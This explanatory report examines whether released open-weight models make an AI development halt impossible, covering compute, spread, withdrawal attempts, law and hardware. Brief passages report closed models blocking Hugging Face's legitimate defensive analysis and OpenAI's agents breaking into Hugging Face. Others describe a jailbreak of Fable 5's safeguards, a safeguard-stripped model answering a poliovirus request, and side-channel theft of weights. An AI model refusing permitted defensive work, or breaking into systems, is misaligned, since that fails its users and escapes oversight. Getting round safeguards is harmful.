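# Released open-weight AI models and what a halt on AI development could still stop

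## What is an open-weight model, and what would a halt stop?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds to what a user types. Anyone who has the weights and suitable chips can run the model without asking its developer. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models are well-known examples. Some researchers have proposed a halt on AI development, meaning an enforced international stop to making general AI systems more capable. Whether the models already published rule out such a halt, or only change what it must target, depends first on what a developer hands over when it publishes weights.

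The main products of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are closed models. The company keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users reach the model through an app or website. The company can cut off access, and a government can force it to. The newspaper Dawn reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that Anthropic took both offline because screening users was so complicated. A developer can't cut off access to a model that people have already copied.

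An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source. The public can read, change and rebuild the whole of an open-source software product. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many supposedly open AI models come without their training data or full code, so outsiders cannot reproduce them from scratch. Outsiders can still run these models and train them further, and those abilities are what matter for a halt.

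### From training to download: DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It has 671 billion weights, according to its technical report (DeepSeek, 2024). The first and usually largest stage of training is pre-training, in which the developer feeds the model a huge quantity of text cut into short pieces called tokens. At each step the model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to give the correct token a higher score. DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

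Post-training is all the training after that. DeepSeek used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Anyone with the weights can continue post-training where the developer stopped, and a published model used as the starting point is called a released base.

The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. AI chips make such totals reachable by performing many operations in parallel. Their speed is commonly compared with that of Nvidia's H100, which performs about 990 trillion operations per second, so a group of chips with sixteen times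 that speed counts as 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s need around a week for a run of 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, the same chips would need nearly six years to train DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSeek had 2,048 chips of a related type, the H800, and reported that training took 2.788 million chip-hours in total, or just under two months. Pre-training took about 2.66 million of those hours and post-training only about 5,000.

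Then DeepSeek put the weights online. The files are not especially large by modern storage standards. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte. Anyone who downloads them can go straight to inference, which means running a trained model to get answers or actions.

Inference takes much less computation than training, and DeepSeek-V3 reduces it further by using a "mixture of experts", a design with many specialised blocks of which only a few run at a time. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes how a router picks 8 of 256 blocks for each token, so only 37 billion of the 671 billion weights, about one in eighteen, are used. All of the weights must still be held in memory, and the memory needed largely determines the minimum hardware. A single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips was enough for the DeepSeek-V3 experiments in *Faster MoE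 LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025). Each chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, for a total of about 1.1 terabytes.

### Training takes thousands of chips and running takes a few

DeepSeek needed 2,048 chips to train the model, and a user needs about eight to run it. That ratio of 256 to 1 is modest because DeepSeek trained with unusually few chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by the company's engineers, contrasts the 2,048 chips with the clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands at Alibaba, ByteDance, Google, xAI and Meta. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, says more generally that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and can then run on a single cluster of only a few.

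Most of the argument about released models depends on training being much easier to detect than running a model. A site with tens of thousands of AI chips draws a great deal of power and takes up a lot of space. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably track down data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A published model can run on eight chips, which fit in one cabinet. A government therefore has far fewer places to watch if it wants to stop training than if it wants to stop people from running a published model.

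The contrast has limits. Eight chips run one copy of a model for a modest number of users, but a company that serves millions of customers needs far more. Barnett also warns that the sharp distinction between training and inference reflects how AI is currently built and may become less clear. Reasoning models already give better answers when they run for longer, which moves some of the computation, and some of the capability, from training to inference.

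### Who publishes weights, and how widely the models have spread

As of late 2026, most of the leading open-weight families come from China: DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, GLM from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and Xiaomi's MiMo. Europe has Mistral, a French company. In the United States, OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Google releases Gemma and Nvidia releases Nemotron. With Llama, Meta did more than any other American company to popularise open weights, but it did not release the weights of its April 2026 model, Muse Spark. It released open weights again in August with Muse Glimmer, the Hindustan Times reported that month.

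The research institute Epoch AI publishes training compute estimates for several of these models, along with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. The table also includes two closed models for comparison, and Epoch AI labels its compute figures for both as speculative.

| Model | Developer | Release | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
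|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | open | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | open | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | December 2025 | open | 4.4 × 10^24 | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
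| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |

The open models were trained with similar amounts of compute, a little more than DeepSeek-V3. Half a year after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 scored about the same with a training run nearly ninety times smaller, if the speculative figure is right. Capability therefore depends on more than compute.

For the spread of these models the fullest count is that of Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, who campaign for more investment in open models and track about 1,500 of them on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. They count 2.04 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, six times the figure of a year earlier. Chinese models account for 1.15 billion, American models for 723 million and European ones for 163 million. Qwen alone has 942.1 million and Llama 476.0 million. (Elsewhere Lambert and Brand give a total of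 over 3 billion for the same list of models, so the totals are better as a guide to scale than as exact numbers.)

Derivative models, which other people make by training or adapting a released base, show the same shift. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Llama's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. Absolute counts are harder to find. In a sample of American and Chinese models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) counts 189 official releases and 1,792 community derivatives, more than nine per release.

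Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files as a download, so automated software tests and repeated fetches inflate the totals. But a company that downloads a model once and runs it on a thousand machines counts as one download, and copies from other sites do not count at all. About three quarters of the downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, a tiny fraction of the size of DeepSeek-V3, so two billion downloads does not mean two billion copies of models near the frontier. The exact number hardly matters for a halt, since a few hundred independent copies of a large model would be as hard to collect as a few million.

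A business that runs an open-weight model on its own servers keeps its data private and can go on using the model if a supplier or government changes its mind. Dawn found that the June episode had pushed several start-up founders toward open-weight models. These models are also common in research. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that among 2026 research papers that used a single model family, 44.0% used an open-weight one, and half of those chose Qwen. Özcan and colleagues expect open-weight models to bring economic benefits like those of open-source software, though they acknowledge that direct studies are scarce.

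### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was around three months. The four-month lag amounts to 8 points on Epoch's index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, and GPT-5.5 came out three days after Kimi K2.6 with 158.2.

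There was no newer general figure by the end of October 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two narrower figures from that autumn, and both show a longer lag. It was about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months on cyber skills.

The four-month figure may also understate the lag of open models more generally. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public benchmarks, whose questions developers can see and train towards, with results on private ones. It finds that the public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The comparison rests on limited data, and private tests may sometimes run open models through outside hosts that degrade their performance, which would exaggerate the gap. But if the result holds, the true lag is closer to eight months than to four.

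A lag in months can hide how far ahead the best closed model is. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, measures each open model's lag from the first closed model that reached the same score on another index. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 already stood at 60. How useful open models are is a separate question. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged in August that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. They did not think this was true of DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025.

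Together, these estimates suggest that a halt beginning tomorrow would leave the public with open-weight models roughly as good as the best ones commercially available four to eight months earlier.

### What a halt is

Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute as Barnett, have written the most detailed draft agreement for a halt. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above a set number of FLOP (low enough to rule out a new run the size of DeepSeek-V3's), track AI chips to check compliance, and restrict research into methods that lower the compute needed for a given capability. Without the research limits, improvements in these methods, known as algorithmic progress, would let developers train more capable models every year under the same compute cap.

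A halt in this sense differs from a pause by one company or country, because competitors would carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They estimate that an agreement between the two countries without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

Scher and colleagues and Barnett would both let people keep using existing AI systems during a halt. Barnett's reason is that current models are not "catastrophically dangerous". He uses the term for models that could cause catastrophic harm, substantially help someone build a system that could, or be modified to do either. He mentions powering down chips only as a last resort, if rival states cannot trust each other's monitoring.

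Supporters want a halt mainly because nobody knows how to make sure that an AI much more capable than people would act as its makers intend, and they believe a failure could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. They add that a halt would also reduce the risks of misuse, mass unemployment and conflict between states. Opponents object that the world would forgo benefits in medicine, science and other areas, and that a halt would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They worry that tracking chips and researchers would give governments tools for repression, that the United States would give up its lead, and that a ban on research would set a bad precedent. Some think that society can adapt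 and build defences as it has with other dangerous technologies, or that AI itself will help solve the safety problem during a much shorter pause. Scher and colleagues accept most of these drawbacks but judge them smaller than the danger.

Released weights raise a separate objection to a halt, one that does not depend on whether a halt is desirable. Anyone can already run models a few months behind the frontier on a handful of chips and train them further. Proponents of this objection conclude that a halt is impossible, because people will keep improving these models wherever they like. The opposing view is that released weights only narrow what a halt must stop. Existing models would stay in use under a halt in any case, and more capable ones still need large training runs that governments can find. Scher and colleagues take this position, writing that preventing people from using published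 models is not feasible but preventing large modifications to them is. The two sides disagree about how much someone can improve a released model with the few chips that nobody is watching, and whether a later release will be dangerous without any modification.

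## Can a released model be withdrawn?

Both sides of that dispute accept that nobody can recall the models already published. A closed model can be withdrawn, and in June 2026 Anthropic disabled one within hours of a US government order. It had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Anthropic sold Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, for general use, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12. It required Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had disabled both models for everybody by late that evening.

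The order was a Commerce Department letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use the models. The newsletter Transformer argued in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market altogether and knew Anthropic could comply only by cutting off everyone.

Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. Their report had alarmed the government. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it considered the finding minor, but it trained a better filter against the technique. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

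### Why the same order would fail on downloaded weights

The order worked because the weights had never left servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners. The government had to write to only one company, within its own jurisdiction, and once that company stopped answering requests to the model, use stopped around the world. Anyone could check that the company had complied by trying to use the model. The same arrangement let Anthropic fix the problem for all users at once, by adding a filter on its side of the connection. The filter is a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers.

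Suppose instead that Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on June 9 and received the same letter three days later. It could have deleted the files from its own page to stop new downloads there. It could have done nothing about the copies people had already made, because a downloaded model runs on the user's own machine with freely available software and never needs to contact its developer. Nobody would have had a list of the people holding copies, and any list would have gone out of date as soon as one of them gave a copy to someone else. Many of them would have lived in countries where a US order has no force. The new filter would not have helped either, since anyone with the weights can run the model without it.

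In Anthropic's own tests, Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI's open-weight family, found the same vulnerabilities that the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find, and reproduced the one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing that the order was unnecessary. But if the result is right, the government spent more than two weeks blocking a capability that people could get from a model it could not block. Lawfare reported that Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence the day after the order and advertised that any enterprise could download it and run it on its own hardware.

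### When developers tried to take weights back

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion weights, only to researchers who requested access and agreed to a non-commercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. CyberScoop soon found the model easy to download through a variety of torrents.

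Meta responded with copyright notices. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law, a copyright owner can ask a website to remove infringing material that its users have posted. Vice reported a notice against one user's copy of LLaMA, and said Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had cautioned people against uploading the weights. On March 20 an agent for Meta (2023) sent a notice to the code-sharing site GitHub about llama-dl, a tool for downloading the models. The agent claimed that most of the many copies other users had made of the tool infringed in the same way, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

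The notice got the tool removed from GitHub but did not affect the torrents. In a US Senate letter of June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained to Mark Zuckerberg that anyone in the world could get the full model "without monitoring or oversight". They also mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA and taken down shortly after release. Stanford could do this because the chatbot ran on the university's own servers, but the LLaMA weights kept circulating. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

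Runway, the company that published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, later removed it. Runway posted the weights on Hugging Face in October 2022. Stability AI, which had supplied computing power, almost immediately asked Hugging Face to take them down, then dropped the request. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the dataset from which developers had drawn Stable Diffusion's training images, contained child sexual abuse material. He recommended that hosts stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safety measures, where feasible. At the end of August 2024 Runway deleted its models from Hugging Face without a public explanation.

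When Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page, programs that automatically downloaded it from there stopped working. Users soon put up a mirror under another name on the same site, as the licence allowed, and anyone could download the model there. By then many people also had the weights on their own computers, along with thousands of variants that hobbyists had trained from them. The deletion caused a few days of inconvenience for people who had relied on Runway's page.

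In April 2024 a team of Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and put two of the three sizes on Hugging Face. About a day later the team withdrew them and apologised, explaining that it had forgotten a required test for toxic output and would republish the models after running it. Users had already copied the weights. They uploaded them to Hugging Face again, and commercial services began offering the larger of the two to paying customers, so WizardLM-2 remained easy to find. The promised official release did not follow in the months afterwards.

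In all of these cases a company sought the removal, and it made little effort to pursue individual holders. No government had banned the models, and Hugging Face was free to leave the copies of Stable Diffusion and WizardLM-2 online. The cases are good evidence of what a developer can achieve by itself, but weaker evidence of what a determined state could do.

### What the law can reach

The weakest tool is the developer's own licence. Meta's later Llama licences let it terminate the agreement if a user breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the model. Meta can enforce this only if it knows who the user is and is able to sue. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Llama models that were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade. Many developers have given up even this right. Microsoft published the two WizardLM-2 models under the Apache 2.0 licence,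 which irrevocably grants permission to copy and use the work. The MIT licence on GLM-5.2 sets almost no conditions.

A copyright notice can get copies removed from a website, and GitHub's response to Meta shows that one notice can take down hundreds of pages, but it can't remove a file from somebody's own disk. GitHub's *Guide to submitting a DMCA takedown notice* explains that an affected user can file a counter-notice, and that GitHub then restores the material within 10 to 14 days unless the claimant goes to court. Whether copyright protects weights at all is unsettled, because an automated process, not a human author, produces the numbers. A developer that has published its weights under an open licence would have no infringement to complain of in any case.

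Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems generally. Withdrawal means preventing a product in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall means getting it returned, taking it out of service or disabling it for the organisations that use it. A provider of open weights could respond to such a request by withdrawing its own files and asking business users to stop, but it could not disable their copies. Because the duty falls on the provider, the Commission could not use Article 93 against other people who had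 downloaded the weights. Someone who runs a model privately as a hobby does not count as a "deployer" under the Act.

California's legislature faced the same limit in 2024 when it passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most expensive AI models. The bill required developers to have the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training a model. In an early draft, the shutdown covered all copies and derivatives on computers in a person's custody or control, and developers of open models feared that they would have to switch off other people's copies. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, later narrowed the text, and the final version covered only the model's training and the copies and derivatives that the developer itself controlled. It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

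The final bill would also have required operators of very large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources of any customer using enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. That would have given the state some control over large training runs in the cloud, but it would rarely have affected the use of a released model. The rule applied to clusters with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s, while a customer running DeepSeek-V3 needs around eight chips. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no court tested either duty.

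### Would a ban on hosting work?

A government could instead target the companies that distribute models and run them for others. Hugging Face is the most obvious target, since most of the common tools for running open models fetch weights from it by default. In September 2026 The Next Web reported that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and had promised to leave it open. The purchase puts the main host inside an American company that already must comply with export controls on its chips. Nvidia also has a strong interest in keeping open models available, since people who run them need chips, and it helped lead the summer's campaign against restrictions on open models.

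MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, opposes a general ban on open models but wants the government to outlaw any that fail a safety assessment. In his view, people would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on the servers of a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law reaches all of these. He argues that a banned model would go underground and become as unattractive to ordinary businesses as stolen credit cards. He compares the idea to laws against guns, copyright infringement and child pornography, which remain worthwhile even though some people break them. He concedes that offshore facilities are a problem and proposes cooperating with China to solve it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that developers lose control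 once weights are public, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. Peng exaggerates the speed for the largest models. A one-terabyte file takes over two hours to download at one gigabit per second and about a day at a tenth of that speed. A ban on the day of release would therefore leave fewer copies than a ban a month later. But WizardLM-2 was online for about a day, which was long enough for people to copy it.

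MacCarthy is right about ordinary users. When Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, programs broke because so many people relied on one host. If Hugging Face had also refused the mirror, many casual users would have moved to another model. Companies that need insurance, contracts and legal advice would almost completely stop using a banned model, and a service with millions of customers could not easily hide. But he goes too far in claiming that people would have to use a platform or a large cloud provider. LLaMA spread by BitTorrent, and someone who owns a suitable server needs no cloud company. Alibaba also runs its own model-sharing site, ModelScope, in China.

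A host can automatically recognise an exact copy of a banned file, but retraining or compressing a model changes its weights, so the copy no longer matches. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company running one on local servers, to a version improved by a US start-up, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. A ban could also hurt cybersecurity defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face analysed the attack by running a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems, because the closed models it tried had blocked the work.

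A hosting ban would reduce harms such as fraud and spam, which grow with the number of people who have a convenient tool. It would help little if one competent group with one copy could cause a catastrophe, because that group is the most likely to have kept a copy or to know where to find one. A halt would, however, close part of the offshore gap. MacCarthy writes only about American law, but a halt would also need China's agreement, and the two governments together could reach Hugging Face, ModelScope and most large cloud companies.

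### Why nobody can prove that a model has been deleted

Even if a model was never released, other governments cannot be sure that its developer has destroyed it. Barnett argues that a state could delete every copy of a dangerous model and still be unable to prove it to a rival. Part of the difficulty is that developers train a model across many chips, which hold many copies of the weights, and save snapshots called "checkpoints" at intervals so that they can resume after a fault. A finished training run leaves many full or nearly full copies, and an inspector would have to account for all of them.

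The weights of a top open model are also easy to move. At around one terabyte, they fit on a portable drive, and copying them leaves the original unchanged. An inspector who watches a developer erase a disk therefore can't tell whether other copies remain, whereas one who watches a crew cut up a missile knows that the country has one fewer. Tamper-proof logs of everything the chips did during training would help, but Barnett points out that someone could still extract the weights through a side-channel attack, which reconstructs data from physical traces such as a chip's power use. The developer poses the greatest risk here because it owns the hardware and can access it far more easily than a thief could.

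Security measures reduce the risk that a model's weights are stolen. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, so that a thief would need longer to copy out a large file and would be easier to catch. Such a measure protects the company against outsiders, but it doesn't reassure a rival government that suspects the company or the state behind it, because the company operates the control.

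Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He argues that if a developer ever trains a catastrophically dangerous model, governments should at a minimum monitor what that developer runs and watch for leaks, though even this might come too late if someone had already taken a copy. If the developer had shared the weights with only a few others, authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but could hardly confirm that they had succeeded. Barnett therefore wants governments to prevent anyone from training such a model.

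### Permanent but overtaken

A released model remains available indefinitely, but it may not remain important. When LLaMA leaked, it outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests, and two senators were concerned enough about its spread to demand an explanation from Meta. The weights are still in circulation, but almost nobody worries about them, because a spammer or hacker today would choose a newer model that is much better and just as easy to get.

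Released models therefore set a minimum level of capability available to anyone, and each stronger release raises it. By mid-2026 the minimum was high. According to the National Law Review, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, an American model about six months older. Even if a government could erase GLM-5.2, the minimum would fall only to the level of the next-best open model.

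A released model can remain dangerous after newer models overtake it. In cybersecurity, an old model loses much of its value to attackers because defenders can use newer ones to find and fix the same flaws first. But a pathogen does not become less deadly when a better model comes out. If an open model can give working instructions for making one, it will still be able to give them ten years later. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy does not report whether the answer would have worked.

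Models would also become outdated more slowly under a halt. At present a released model loses its importance within a year or two because developers keep building better ones. If a halt succeeded, the strongest open model at the time would stay near the frontier for as long as the halt lasted, and people would have years to find new uses for it and train it further.

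## Could a halt stop people from running released models?

Since nobody can recall the copies, a government that wanted to stop people from using a released model would have to control the machines that run it. How many machines that means depends on the model's size. Mistral Large 4, for example, is among the larger open models. Mistral announced its release at the end of October 2026, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, confirmed that the weights were on Hugging Face. The model has about 1.05 trillion weights. Like DeepSeek-V3, it is a mixture of experts, and it uses about 52 billion of its weights for each token.

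### The memory a trillion-weight model needs

A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of binary digits, or bits. At 8 bits (one byte) per weight, 1.05 trillion weights fill 1.05 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 14 would hold the whole model. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes half the space and would fit on seven chips. Storing weights in fewer bits, which engineers call quantisation, makes each number less exact, much like rounding 3.14159 to 3.1.

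The real files are somewhat bigger than this, because quantisation usually leaves the most sensitive weights at higher precision. The chips also need memory for the intermediate results that a model stores for every token in a conversation, so longer conversations and additional users take more memory. Unsloth, a company that makes compressed versions of open models, lists the file sizes and the total memory to allow for in its guide *Mistral Large 4*.

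| Version | File size | Memory needed in use | H100s | Price of the chips | Agreement with full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,115 GB | 1,200 GB | 15 | about $470,000 | – |
| 4-bit | 605 GB | 630 GB | 8 | about $250,000 | 97.8% |
| 2-bit | 378 GB | 390 GB | 5 | about $160,000 | 95.6% |
| 1-bit | 233 GB | 256 GB | 4 | about $125,000 | 90.6% |

The prices assume roughly $31,000 per H100, based on an estimate by Scher and colleagues that 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and leave out the rest of the server. The last column shows how often the compressed model's first choice for the next token matches the full model's. Unsloth measured this on its own product. Matching single tokens is only a rough guide to how well the model finishes a long task, where one early mistake can spoil the rest.

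The 4-bit version loses little by this measure, so a serious user needs about eight H100s and a quarter of a million dollars. Few hobbyists would pay that, but a university department, a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed. Stanciuc reports that Mistral's own compressed version runs on four of Nvidia's B200s or B300s.

People can also run the model much more cheaply if they accept a slower, less exact version. Apple's most expensive desktop computers have one large pool of memory that the graphics processor can use. According to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026), staff at Hugging Face ran Mistral Large 4 on a single Mac with 512 gigabytes of memory at about 15 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. They must have used one of the smaller versions, since the 4-bit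 file would not fit. Unsloth says its smallest version should fit on a machine with 256 gigabytes. Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple's Mac Studio* put the price of a Mac with that much memory at $12,300.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Its official 4-bit release takes up 1.56 terabytes, more than 16 H100s can hold. But Tom's Hardware's *Homelabber's second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s* describes a hobbyist who ran an 865-gigabyte version at home. He kept nearly all of it in slower, cheaper kinds of memory and used two old gaming cards for the parts that every token passes through. The machine wrote 3.11 tokens per second, about the pace of someone talking.

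The amount of hardware needed for a given capability is also falling. The Tom's Hardware article *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* compares models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42 with 320 billion weights, while the preview version of Mistral Large 4 scored 38 with more than three times as many. At 4 bits per weight, GLM-5.3-Flash takes up about 160 gigabytes, so three H100s would run it with memory to spare. A rule that covered only machines big enough for today's largest models would miss smaller machines that will soon be able to run equally capable models.

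### Small models on ordinary computers

Most people who run models at home use much smaller ones. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B has 27 billion weights, which take up 27 gigabytes at 8 bits each or 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold either version, though the larger one leaves little room for a long conversation.

Epoch AI found in 2025 that one RTX 5090 graphics card, which then cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. This appears to be the latest measurement of its kind. Epoch AI warned that the lag in everyday use may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. Closed models have also improved a lot since then, so the 6-to-12-month range may no longer hold.

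*What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026) describes a smaller, more recent test, in which a programmer ran three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a laptop with 36 gigabytes of memory. The models passed nearly every check on routine work such as calling software tools, pulling data out of sentences and writing short functions. They were less reliable at precise work. The smallest, for example, got only two of six text-matching patterns right. The largest model was three times the size of the smallest, but it passed only four more checks than the smallest did, out of the 87 that all three completed.

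The released models that can run on gaming computers and laptops are useful assistants, and a spammer or fraudster could use them too. They are far less capable than the models that make people want a halt. But controlling them would mean controlling those computers, which is a far bigger job than controlling servers with data-centre chips.

### What the owner of a few chips can't do

Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. They can hold one copy of Mistral Large 4 at 8 bits, or two at 4 bits with only about 35 gigabytes of working memory left for each. An owner who wants to run many conversations at once would do better with a single 4-bit copy, which leaves about 675 gigabytes for working memory.

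A data centre with 100,000 H100s could hold 12,500 copies at 4 bits. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that Mistral trained the model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. At four chips per copy, that cluster could run at least 950 copies.

The number of copies matters less than the number of tokens they produce, since one copy can work on many conversations in turn. Producing a token takes roughly two operations for each active weight, one multiplication and one addition, or about 104 billion operations for Mistral Large 4. Sixteen H100s together perform almost 16 quadrillion operations per second, so they could produce at most about 150,000 tokens per second. Real machines reach only a small fraction of that, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If they reached one per cent, they would produce 1,500 tokens per second, enough for a hundred AI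 agents that each run as fast as the 512-gigabyte Mac.

This is a cautious guess, and skilled engineers would probably do better. A hundred agents working day and night could be very useful to a criminal gang or a small research group. At the same efficiency, the data centre with 100,000 chips could run more than 600,000 agents. Sixteen chips could not serve millions of customers or replace the staff of a large AI company.

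### Letting a model work longer

People can often get better results from a model without further training by letting it do more work on each problem, which is called inference scaling. The two main methods are to have the model write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, and to have it make many separate attempts and let the user or another program pick the best. The second method works well when a good answer is easy to recognise, as when a program can be checked with tests.

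Supporters of a halt worry about inference scaling because a released model might become dangerous just by running longer, without any training run for inspectors to find. The evidence on how much running longer improves a model is mixed, at least for small models. In the Gemma 4 tests, the smallest model answered all eight database questions correctly when it reasoned first and only five when it did not. The largest model wrote ten working functions out of ten in 51 seconds without reasoning, but five out of ten in 14 minutes with it.

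The time needed grows with the amount of work. Mistral plots the average token use of leading open models on a coding benchmark in millions per task. Most of these are tokens that the model reads, which takes much less time than writing them. But if a task needed a million written tokens, the Mac would take over 18 hours to produce them. A thousand attempts of that length would take it about two years. At the speed assumed above, sixteen H100s would need about a week for the thousand attempts, and the large data centre could make more than six million attempts in that time.

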